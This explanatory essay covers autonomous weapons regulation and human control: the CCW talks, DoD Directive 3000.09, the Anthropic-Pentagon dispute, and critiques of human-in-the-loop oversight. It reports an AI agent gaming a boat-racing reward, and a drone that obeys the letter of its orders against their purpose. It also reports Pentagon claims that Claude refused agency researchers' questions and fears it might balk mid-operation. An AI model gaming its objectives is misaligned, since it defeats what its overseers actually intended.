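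Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict others, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The coalition's *Statement on Box V* (2026) adds that control depends partly on whether users understand how the system functions. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch, a leading member, asked for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control, though it would accept other wording that kept the same substance.

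The states that want a treaty hold a wider range of views. Austria says that humans must always remain in control over autonomous weapons. Bangladesh accepts that control can be indirect but worries that human involvement could become "merely remote or procedural". Ireland, France and Switzerland have argued, with the Red Cross, that the law does not necessarily demand direct control of the weapon. The best-known supporters of a treaty therefore hold something close to the weaker version of the view for attacks on objects, and most of the movement does not demand direct human control over each use of force.

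### Weapons that already lack such control

Critics object that armed forces have long used weapons that would fail this test. Horowitz and Scharre argue that any usable idea of human control must account for the weapons people already use. Their example is a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too distant to see. The pilot knows about the target only from sensors and computers, may have only seconds to decide, and relies on a computer to guide the missile. They still count this as meaningful human control.

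The pilot's case is fairly easy to answer because the pilot has chosen a particular aircraft, but air defence is harder. Singapore's delegate described a system facing threats that arrive within seconds, too fast for a human to intervene meaningfully while it operates. If a person had to approve every attack, a ship could not use its automatic guns against a salvo of missiles, and few governments would give those guns up.

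The weaker version of this view can allow automatic guns that defend ships. These guns fire at incoming missiles and aircraft near the ship for as long as the crew leaves them switched on. The Red Cross argues that its proposed limits reflect how armed forces already use existing autonomous weapons. Landmines also attack without anyone choosing the victim, but they support the campaigners' case more than their critics'. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines by treaty, largely because a mine cannot tell a soldier from a child.

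Horowitz and Scharre also ask what human control would add if an autonomous weapon could one day obey every existing rule. They report that some supporters see control as a way to comply with the law of war, so a weapon that complies meets their requirement. Others want a new principle, on a par with proportionality, that would make a weapon without meaningful human control illegal even if it broke no other rule. The moral argument needs this new principle. The texts that states have negotiated mostly treat control as a means of compliance, so people persuaded by the moral argument have reason to find them disappointing.

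### How the wording changed in Geneva

Since 2014 the talks have taken place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus.

By 2025 the experts were working with "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as their main term instead of "meaningful human control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records the chair asking whether the new term allowed for people sometimes exercising control indirectly, for instance before the system selects a target. If so, a commander could exercise all control in advance.

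The December 2025 draft did not rule that out, but it set conditions. It prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. States were to limit the types of targets, duration, area and number of engagements, keep the weapon within a defined perimeter, and ensure that someone could deactivate it in time or that it would disable itself. The software was not to change the mission significantly without human intervention. Most of these measures were worded with "should", however, and Human Rights Watch complained that the draft did not make a lack of control a ground for prohibition.

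At the final round, which ended in the early hours of 5 September 2026, the chair proposed changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel's delegate welcomed the change, saying that the original wording, as a single concept, made it easy to read the phrase as meaning continuous human supervision of the weapon. Britain's delegate thought human mechanisms were only one part of the control that might be needed. On that view, a software boundary that keeps a drone inside a valley could count as control, as long as a person had judged it suitable. Human Rights Watch (2026) had strongly recommended attaching "human" to both words. The reversed phrase is closer to the US policy standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", which doesn't specify who exercises the judgment or when.

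The experts adopted their report by consensus. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes, and the final text does not mention ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Before the adoption, Türkiye said for the record that the text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control, according to a United Nations transcript of the talks' last evening.

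The report contains a working characterisation of autonomous weapons, which is the closest thing so far to an international definition. The chair explained that it depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. It distinguishes a specific group of targets from a whole class of targets, much as the American directive does.

### The vote and the review conference

Supporters of a treaty won a large majority on 29 October 2026, when a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution urging negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. According to Excélsior, the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it. China abstained. The committee passed its first resolution on the subject in 2023 by 164 to 5, without American opposition, but that text mainly asked the secretary-general for a report. The United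 States may therefore have opposed the 2026 resolution partly because the text was stronger, as well as because American policy had changed.

Such resolutions are not binding. The decision lay with the convention's review conference, which ran from 16 November to early on 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a binding agreement. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots called for a one-year mandate to negotiate it (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). In October, the United States had suggested a five-year process leading to a non-binding document.

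Khaama Press reported that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide its own methods of human control, according to the United Nations' transcript of the preparatory meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

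The compromise gives the expert group two years. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, as WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. The group can also recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including a binding protocol, according to Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding agreement was still open.

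The convention's parties could still agree to negotiate a treaty, but any one of them can block that in 2028. Supporters could instead write a treaty among themselves outside the convention, as states did with anti-personnel mines. No opponent could veto that treaty, but the countries with the most advanced autonomous weapons would probably not sign it. South Africa, which wants negotiations to begin, has warned that moving them elsewhere could deepen the divisions.

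### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, the AI company Anthropic tried to limit by contract how the Pentagon could use its Claude models. US defence and intelligence agencies had reportedly used the models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic asked for two exceptions, fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance of Americans. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, quote the company as saying it did not believe today's most advanced models were "reliable enough to be used in fully autonomous weapons", and report its view that using them this way would endanger American troops and civilians.

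Anthropic's stated objection is the practical argument about prediction, applied to one kind of software at one time. The objection would no longer apply if models became reliable enough, and Anthropic did not say that a machine must never choose whom to kill.

In response, President Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology, and in March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon feared that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cost lives. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, repeated the charge on television on 20 November, saying that Anthropic barred uses such as battlefield management and weapons development. The two exceptions Anthropic had described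 were much narrower. The same article cites a CNBC report that the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and the results conflict. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that in August a federal court in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that the Pentagon's finding only had to be reasonable and that the law did not require hostile intent. It relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, and that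 Anthropic had said a potential operation would breach its terms. The dissenting judge thought the statute required malicious intent. The appeal concerned the government's power to exclude a supplier, so the ruling did not settle how much human control an autonomous weapon needs.

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, as Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse wrote that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

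## The view that commanders can set limits in advance

The US government, among others, holds that people can exercise the necessary judgement before a weapon is launched. They do this when they design the weapon, test it, approve it for service and order its use, and nobody has to do it again for each shot. On this view, an officer who sends a drone over a valley at noon makes the decision that matters, provided the officer knows how the drone behaves and sets limits that will still make sense at three o'clock.

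### The case for deciding beforehand

Commanders have always made decisions ahead of events. A cruise missile, for example, can fly for an hour or more after someone has chosen its target. An autonomous weapon leaves more to be decided after launch, but supporters of this view see this as a difference of degree. The legal article *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon covers mundane systems that have existed for decades.

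Judgements made in advance may also be better than those made during an attack. A planning staff with a day to work can check the imagery, consult a lawyer and argue, while a Patriot operator had about 15 seconds. Testers can run targeting software against thousands of scenes and count how often it mistakes a lorry for a launcher. They can measure an operator's errors too, but operators differ from one another and get tired. In a 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government argued that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. Some attacks also come too fast, or under too much radio jamming, for anyone to approve each shot.

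Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI determining which targets to hit. But Bradley says humans must first have confidence that it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered", as reported in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

That confidence is hard to get because circumstances change after the order. Limits on time and area help by making a change less likely while the weapon is active. Suppose civilian vehicles use a road in a valley at random, about once every ten hours. If a drone is allowed to attack there for two hours, the chance that at least one will appear is about 18%. If it is allowed to attack for 20 minutes, the chance is about 3%. An officer who knows the traffic can decide whether that risk is acceptable without seeing each vehicle. The argument is strongest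 at sea or in the air, where there are few civilians, and weakest in a town, where nobody knows how often civilians will appear and the rate can rise sharply within minutes.

A decision made in advance also depends on the information behind it. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that early in the war with Iran, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school it had labelled a military facility, reportedly because its data were out of date. The strike killed an estimated 120 children. Nothing in the published account suggests that a weapon chose the target by itself. A person who approved the strike using the same data could have made the same mistake, but someone watching live video of the playground might have stopped it.

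### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The most detailed official version of this view is the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the source of the definitions used so far. Its central rule concerns design: an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must leave its commander and operator room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The rest is mostly procedure. If the Air Force wanted a drone that could attack any launcher of a given type it found, the procedure would go roughly like this:

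1. The Air Force designs the drone to complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If the drone cannot do that, it must break off or get more input from an operator before continuing. Its controls must make clear to a trained operator what the system will do, what the operator has to do, and how to switch functions on and off.
2. Before formal development, three officials review the plans: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design leaves room for human judgement and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also need a preliminary legal review.
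3. Engineers test the drone in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. They also have to show that they can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves.
4. Before the drone enters service, a second panel reviews it, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research. This time the officials need results instead of plans, along with a complete legal review, adequate training for operators, and monitoring to catch changes in the drone's surroundings, data or use.
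5. Commanders use the drone only in ways that fit its testing and approval. If the Air Force later changes the algorithms, the mission or the types of target so much that the old approval no longer covers them, the drone goes through both reviews again.

The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. It gives no figure for what is acceptable.

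#### Which weapons skip the senior review

Four groups of weapons need no approval from the senior officials. They still have to pass the ordinary legal reviews and testing.

| Exempt weapon | Example |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode | A drone that attacks only vehicles an operator has selected |
| Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at equipment | A ship's automatic guns, used against incoming missiles |
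| Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, and fire only at equipment | A gun that protects a robot boat from attack drones |
| Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment | A jammer that chooses which radar to jam |

The two defensive exemptions do not cover human targets, so a sentry gun that selects and shoots people would need senior review even if a soldier beside it could switch it off. A commander also cannot use an exempt weapon in some other way without getting approval first.

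The directive's exclusions include cyber weapons, mines, unarmed drones, missiles that an operator guides by laser, and any system that is not a weapon. The last exclusion seems to cover software that recommends targets to a headquarters, even though such software can influence an attack as much as anything on board a drone.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the design and testing rules. Since the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year, Congress has required notice of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress also gets an annual report on which lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed. Senior officials have not confirmed whether the United States is developing such weapons, so outsiders cannot tell how often reviewers reject one.

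#### Whether the Pentagon does the work beforehand

If judgement happens mainly in design and testing, that work must be done properly. The October 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office gives some reason to doubt that it is. KJZZ reported that three of the ten project officials surveyed did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, and four said their projects' requirements did not align with the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI.

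The auditors also found that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The office responsible had filled three of its ten posts. This matters for autonomous weapons because senior reviewers are supposed to check that any AI in a weapon is consistent with the plan. However, the survey was small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all of them were weapons. The findings are better evidence that the reviews had weak support than that a bad weapon passed review.

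In 2023 Human Rights Watch called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks, but accepted that it showed the Pentagon was serious about having a process.

### Why it does not require a human in the loop

Pentagon officials often describe the policy as stricter than it is. In June 2026 one told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive sets out how to get approval for weapons that select their own targets, and its rules and definitions do not contain the phrase "in the loop". If an operator had to approve every attack, no weapon would select its own targets and the directive's senior review would be unnecessary.

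The Congressional Research Service states that human judgement over the use of force means broader involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. The term "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. According to a US government paper from 2018, the right level of human judgement can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. Critics can fairly reply that such a flexible standard is hard to violate.

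The directive determines only when a weapon needs extra scrutiny, and does not prohibit or permit any particular kind, as Lawfare explains. People have been confused about this for years. A former official whose office rewrote the directive recalled in War on the Rocks that advocacy groups seemed to think the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many people who worked there believed the policy banned them.

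The official's statement may describe how US forces use AI today more accurately than it describes the rules. The difference matters because those forces can change their practice without anyone changing the directive.

Scharre and Michael Horowitz, who wrote the three-part definition of meaningful human control described in the previous section, also helped to write the policy. Scharre led the working group that drafted the original directive in 2012, and he annotated the new one in *NOTEWORTHY* (Scharre, 2023). Horowitz was responsible for updating the directive in 2022. Both the definition and the directive call for informed operators, tested weapons and knowledge of the conditions of use, but the directive is less strict about what the operator must know about the particular target.

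### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The memorandum also replaced one from the Biden era and told agencies to adopt AI faster.

The deadline was 3 September. By 5 December 2026 no updated directive had appeared in public and no report had described its contents, so the 2023 directive was still the latest public version. The Pentagon could have finished an update without releasing it, but the law requires it to notify the defence committees in Congress of any change within 30 days.

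The memorandum contains only hints about what the update might say. It calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command", and it holds commanders accountable for lawful use at every level. It neither repeats nor withdraws the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgement. It requires systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A commander could meet that definition by watching a weapon's results and correcting it before the next flight, even if the commander could not stop an attack in progress.

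Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that an update that significantly reduced safeguards and disrupted reviews would risk friendly fire and civilian harm, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Horowitz was less worried, telling NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons and that the existing text was written to adapt to new technology. He still thought Congress should put the human role in decisions to use force into law. The Senate's draft defence bill would partly do so by forbidding the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not define those levels, so the requirement would be as ambiguous in law as it is in the directive.

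### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on joint targeting, the official procedure for deciding what to fire at. The doctrine is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it. Bloomberg News obtained a copy and, in a report carried by NDTV, described a new chapter on what the armed forces expect in the future.

According to that chapter, current systems have a human in the loop, meaning that a person initiates the action. The chapter predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which puts the human on the loop. It adds that the speed of future warfare and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

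When Bloomberg asked about this, a Pentagon official replied that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is compatible with the doctrine if the official was describing the present and the doctrine was describing a possible future, but then "always" applies only to current practice. The word "critical" is also open to interpretation, since someone could class the choice of an area and a type of target as the critical decision and each later shot as carrying it out.

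The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. It says that depending on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas that call for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not supply them. An appendix holds commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, whatever automated tools they use. Under the advance view, then, the machine may take over more of the steps, but the commander is still responsible for the result.

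### Britain's change of wording

British policy has loosened in a similar way. In its 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft, the Ministry of Defence promised that British weapons would always operate under human control. In its 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, it instead promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person could provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand. For example, the ministry said, a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles might have to open fire faster than anyone could react. It still ruled out weapons that would operate without any such involvement.

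A House of Lords committee examined the policy in *Proceed with Caution* (2023) and called for human control at every stage of an autonomous weapon's life. Britain had no working definition of such weapons, and the committee pressed the government to adopt one, but ministers declined. That makes the promise difficult to check, because nobody can say exactly which weapons it covers. The committee and ministers were closer on the human role than their language suggests, because the committee put particular weight on control over deployment, which an officer can exercise before launch.

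### Mission command with a machine as subordinate

Limits on time, place and target restrict what a subordinate may do. Mission command also tells the subordinate the purpose of the operation, and Hepworth and colleagues apply it to machines in *Meaningful Human Command*. They ask whether a person with authority and accountability is really commanding the machine, which that person can do without steering each action. This approach is attractive because people already accept that a general can command a battalion without approving every shot.

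The comparison holds only if a machine can be a subordinate in the relevant sense, and Hepworth and colleagues leave open how far it can. A rough way to check is to use the seven principles of mission command in US Army doctrine: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance.

Competence is the easiest requirement for a machine to meet, because testers can measure it, at least in conditions like those of the test. Mission orders also look feasible, since the drone that took high-level commands from an F-22 pilot in October 2026 worked out its own manoeuvres. Risk acceptance stays with the commander, because a drone has nothing to lose.

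Trust applies only partly to machines. A commander can rely on a drone with a good record, but a human subordinate also has to trust that the commander will back an honest decision that turns out badly, and a drone has no equivalent of that trust. The remaining principles are the hardest to apply. A lieutenant who hears the commander's intent infers much that was left unsaid from training, the law and ordinary life. Disciplined initiative means departing from the letter of an order when it no longer serves its purpose, and knowing when not to. A machine that did this well would deserve to be called a subordinate, but it would also be harder to predict than one that stayed within fixed limits.

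### Advance control directives

The Australian researcher Kate Devitt has proposed a more formal way to decide beforehand. It is based on the advance care directive, in which patients state while still competent which treatments to give or withhold if they later become unable to decide. In an advance control directive, people would authorise an autonomous system's actions in a future situation through a kind of contract drawn up before deployment. Devitt has in mind situations where events move faster than a person can think, and others where they move so slowly, as on a months-long undersea patrol, that no person could stay alert and well informed throughout.

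A directive for an armed drone might limit its targets, area and hours of operation, forbid attacks within a set distance of any building, and require the drone to return home if it can't determine its position. The officer, the lawyer and the engineer who knows the software's error rates could each sign it. They would then do the slow, careful part of the decision before the mission, when there is time for it, and investigators would have a record of what each person had accepted.

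The medical comparison is weaker in two respects. A patient authorises their own treatment, whereas a commander authorises harm to other people, who have not agreed to it. A doctor also reads the patient's directive and can notice that it does not fit the case, but no person reviews the drone's directive at the moment of attack.

### Keeping to the words and missing the purpose

Suppose the directive allows the drone to destroy any launcher of a given type, in a given area, between two and four o'clock. At half past two, the enemy crew abandons its launcher and friendly troops start towing it away. A soldier with the same order would hold fire without being told, because the purpose was to stop the enemy from launching rockets. The drone might fire, because the target type, place and time all still meet the directive's terms.

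Software has often met the terms of its instructions without doing what people intended. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. It found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it scored well without finishing the race. A training reward differs from an order in plain language, and current AI models are far better at working out what people mean. But the person writing an order still cannot list every case in which it should not apply.

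The objection affects the two proposals differently. An advance control directive can fail in cases its drafters forgot. They can add a rule about friendly troops only if someone thinks of it, but the limits on area, time and number of attacks cap the damage from a forgotten case. Mission command is meant to deal with these cases, since the subordinate knows the purpose of the order and can see when the order no longer serves it. But a machine with that freedom can also misinterpret the purpose, and there are then no tight limits to contain the damage. A commander can combine the two by giving the machine both a purpose and strict limits, and letting it use the purpose only as a reason to hold fire. The drone could then decline to attack the towed launcher but could not look for a target outside the valley.

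That arrangement makes missed targets more likely, which some commanders will not accept in a hard fight. It also depends on the machine detecting that something is wrong, as does Directive 3000.09's requirement that a weapon stop or ask for input if it cannot keep to the commander's intentions. A drone can detect that it has lost its position and turn back, but if it mistakes friendly troops for an enemy crew, it detects no problem that would make it stop or ask for input.

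## The view that a person in the loop does not ensure control

Some engineers and lawyers think that having a person approve each shot is often a weaker safeguard than it looks, for example when a drone mistakes friendly troops for an enemy crew. A human-in-the-loop rule specifies when a person has to act, but not whether that person can tell a good target from a bad one or has any real chance to refuse. These critics would rather regulate the person and the machine together, as one system. They disagree about how much the machine should do. Some want more automation, and at least one supports meaningful human control.

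### Why the Defense Science Board rejected levels

The Defense Science Board is a committee of outside advisers to the US defence secretary. Its task force report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of "levels of autonomy" and told the department to stop using such levels. Programme managers had turned scales like Sheridan's into development plans, treating a vehicle as better if it had reached a higher level.

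The task force objected that a single level cannot describe a whole mission, a limit that Sheridan and Verplank had set on their own scale. The plans also directed money and programmers towards what the computer could do alone, and away from the screens and tools that show a supervisor what it is doing. The resulting machines worked well in expected conditions but were brittle, needing extra people whenever something unexpected happened.

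The task force still supported automation. It found that the armed forces were neglecting software that already worked, such as automatic landing and automatic return after a lost radio link. Small drones often needed two soldiers, one to fly and one to watch raw video. The task force thought one part-time operator could run several drones with existing software.

It proposed that designers examine a system from three angles instead of using levels. For the drone over the valley, they would first ask who needs what from the software, since the operator, the leader coordinating several aircraft and the mission commander make different decisions. They would then ask how the division of work should change between planning, flight and landing, or when something unexpected disrupts the plan. Finally, they would look for what gets worse when the software improves something else. For example, a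 route planner that is excellent in normal weather may be slow to detect that its plan no longer fits the conditions.

The task force's own examples show why the last question matters. Planners expected to keep about 20 drone patrols in the air, but demand rose to 85 round-the-clock patrols, each with its own large support staff. Extra data from the Predator required 30% more analysts, yet only 5% of what it collected reached soldiers on foot. The level assigned to the aircraft would not have revealed any of these problems.

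*DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing by the head of the Pentagon's autonomy research group, took the framework as a starting point. But the framework is hard to turn into a rule because it gives designers questions to ask without setting a standard that a system must meet.

### How a machine changes the supervisor's job

In *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues welcomed the board's findings and criticised an assumption behind the levels, that a computer can take over one part of a person's work without changing the rest. They call this assumption the substitution myth.

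Suppose software takes over the search of the drone's video. The operator used to look at the whole valley and now looks at the objects the software has flagged. The operator must set the search criteria, notice when the software is missing things, and judge each flagged object without having watched what was around it. The operator still presses the approve button, but may know less than before when doing so. Bradshaw and colleagues list this among the common results of automation: designers expect people to need less knowledge, but people end up needing different knowledge and losing the context for their decisions.

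They also distinguish two meanings of "autonomy": *self-sufficiency* is how much a machine can do without help, and *self-directedness* is how much people allow it to do. People over-trust a machine when its freedom exceeds its ability, and under-use it when its ability exceeds its freedom. NASA under-used the early Mars rovers, for example, managing them closely through a large team of engineers because a mistake would have been so serious. Even when freedom and ability match, people can fail to understand what a capable machine is doing. A rule that someone must approve each action reduces the machine's freedom but does not make the machine easier to understand.

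Any effort the machine does save tends to go into new work. Bradshaw and colleagues cite the "law of stretched systems", according to which organisations use each improvement to do more, faster. The growth in drone patrols fits this well. Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018) repeated the warning for weapons buyers in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, rejecting the beliefs that automation reduces staffing, training and errors.

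The 2013 article is an essay that argues from examples rather than new measurements. It predicted that even the best machines would stay narrow for the foreseeable future. Current AI models are not narrow, but I don't think the main argument depends on that prediction.

 A more capable machine takes over more of the work, and so changes the supervisor's job more.

### Adding a human without deciding what the human is for

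Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers make a similar mistake, which they call the MABA-MABA trap. The name comes from the lists engineers once drew up of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Machines are consistent and fast, and people are good with context, so a lawmaker worried about an algorithm adds a person and expects the strengths of both. The combined process can just as easily be as slow as the person and as rigid as the machine.

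The three law professors take no side on whether people or algorithms should make a given decision. Their complaint is that laws rarely specify the person's purpose. They count nine possible ones:

- correcting the machine's errors or biases
- taking over, or shutting things down, when it fails
- giving reasons for a decision
- protecting the dignity of the people affected
- carrying responsibility
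- standing in for human values, or serving as proof that somebody did something
- slowing the process down
- preserving a job
- helping users deal with the system

A person may be placed in the loop to correct errors, to slow an attack down, or to take the blame, and each purpose calls for different arrangements. Someone who corrects errors needs evidence and time. Someone could slow an attack down without finding any errors, and someone who is there to take the blame only has to be recorded as responsible. Unless a rule specifies the purpose, nobody can check whether the person is achieving it.

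A fraud-detection system in Michigan shows both the value and the limits of adding a human reviewer. It accused people of cheating on unemployment benefits and began seizing tax refunds and wages, at first with no human involved. Crootof and colleagues report that 93% of the accusations made without human review were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person reviewed. If the two sets of cases were similar, the reviewers removed many false accusations. But a state that only checked whether a human had reviewed each case would have approved a process that was wrong almost half the time.

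The researcher Ben Green, whose work Crootof and colleagues draw on, goes further. Green examined more than forty government policies that require human oversight of algorithms, and argues that such requirements can legitimise faulty systems without fixing them. An agency that buys a bad scoring program can answer its critics by pointing to the official who signs off each score. Green also sees something circular in asking people to check systems that agencies bought because the systems were supposed to outperform people. Green proposes moving oversight from the individual to the institution.

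European law has the same gap. It gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions but, as Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* points out, no guidance on judging the quality of the review. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) finds that British and EU rules favour certain arrangements that may not achieve their aims, and that many failures are outside the human's control. Lobel (2024) goes further in *Automation Rights*, using evidence that automation works well in fields such as health care and transport to argue that the law should also determine when to leave the human out.

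### Why the loop fails for networks of AI tools

In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues that military decisions no longer resemble a loop, a single repeating decision with a person involved at some point. DiNapoli's first example is a driver using adaptive cruise control, who is in the loop if the loop is driving as a whole, but only on it if the loop is keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. The same problem arises when a fighter pilot gives a drone a general order and leaves the rest to the drone. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, would class a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop.

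The problem gets worse when each program relies on the output of another. In a 2020 exercise, the US Army tested three programs in a chain. TITAN combined data from many sensors, Prometheus used the data to recognise threats and produce coordinates, and FIRESTORM matched each target with a weapon. An officer who approves the final match is in the loop by any ordinary definition, but software has already selected the data to combine, classified something as a threat and calculated its location. If each program were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, about one recommendation in seven would contain a mistake, and the officer might not be able to see where it came from.

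None of the three programs is a weapon, so Directive 3000.09 does not cover them. DiNapoli wants a standard for all AI used in targeting and borrows the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control". DiNapoli defines control as generally meaningful if a human can understand and shape the system's outcomes. People can do this when designing and testing the system, operating it, or overseeing it, and less involvement at one stage requires more at another. DiNapoli does not require that anyone be able to stop a particular attack. This position is close to the American view that judgement can come in advance, and many campaigners would not recognise it as what they mean by the phrase.

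DiNapoli gives the example of the Army's C-RAM gun, which shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. Its operator has so little time to approve a target that the approval may be a rubber stamp. DiNapoli nevertheless thinks people can have meaningful control of the gun even in its fully automatic mode, because engineers programmed and tested its decision-making. Both claims can be true, but in that case the control comes from the engineers and the operator's approval adds little.

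### What effective oversight would require

These critics do not share a single checklist, but their arguments point to four conditions for a person whose job is to catch mistakes:

1. The rule states what the person is there to do.
2. The person has enough time and information to do it.
3. The person has the authority to refuse, and can use it in practice.
4. Someone has tested the person and the machine together, in realistic conditions, and measured how well the pair performs.

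In a hypothetical headquarters, software proposes targets and an officer must approve each one before it goes any further. The software sends 600 proposals in a ten-hour shift. This pace is plausible, as DiNapoli cites a report that AI helped Israel's army assemble new targets in Gaza faster than the army could attack them. The arrangement fully satisfies a human-in-the-loop rule, because no proposal goes forward without the officer's approval.

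| Condition | What the officer has |
|---|---|
| Stated purpose | An order to "review proposals", with no mention of what to look for |
| Time and information | One minute per proposal, with a map position, a cropped image and a confidence score |
| Authority to refuse | One click to approve, but a written explanation to a superior for each refusal |
| Joint testing | None; the contractor tested the software alone |

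If a proper check against the original video and intelligence reports takes ten minutes, an officer who does nothing else can check 60 of the 600 proposals in a shift. To keep up, the officer must approve the other 540 unchecked. If 5% of the proposals are wrong, an officer who picks 60 at random and makes no mistakes will catch about three of the 30 bad ones. The other 27 go forward with a record that a human approved them.

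The headquarters could fix the post by cutting the number of proposals to 60 or assigning ten officers, and by giving the officers the original material. It could make refusing as easy as approving. It could also add proposals it knows to be wrong, count how many the officers catch, and remove all the planted proposals before any leave the room. These changes require more officers or slow the work, and a commander who bought the software to go faster may not want them.

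### Whether a simple rule is easier to enforce

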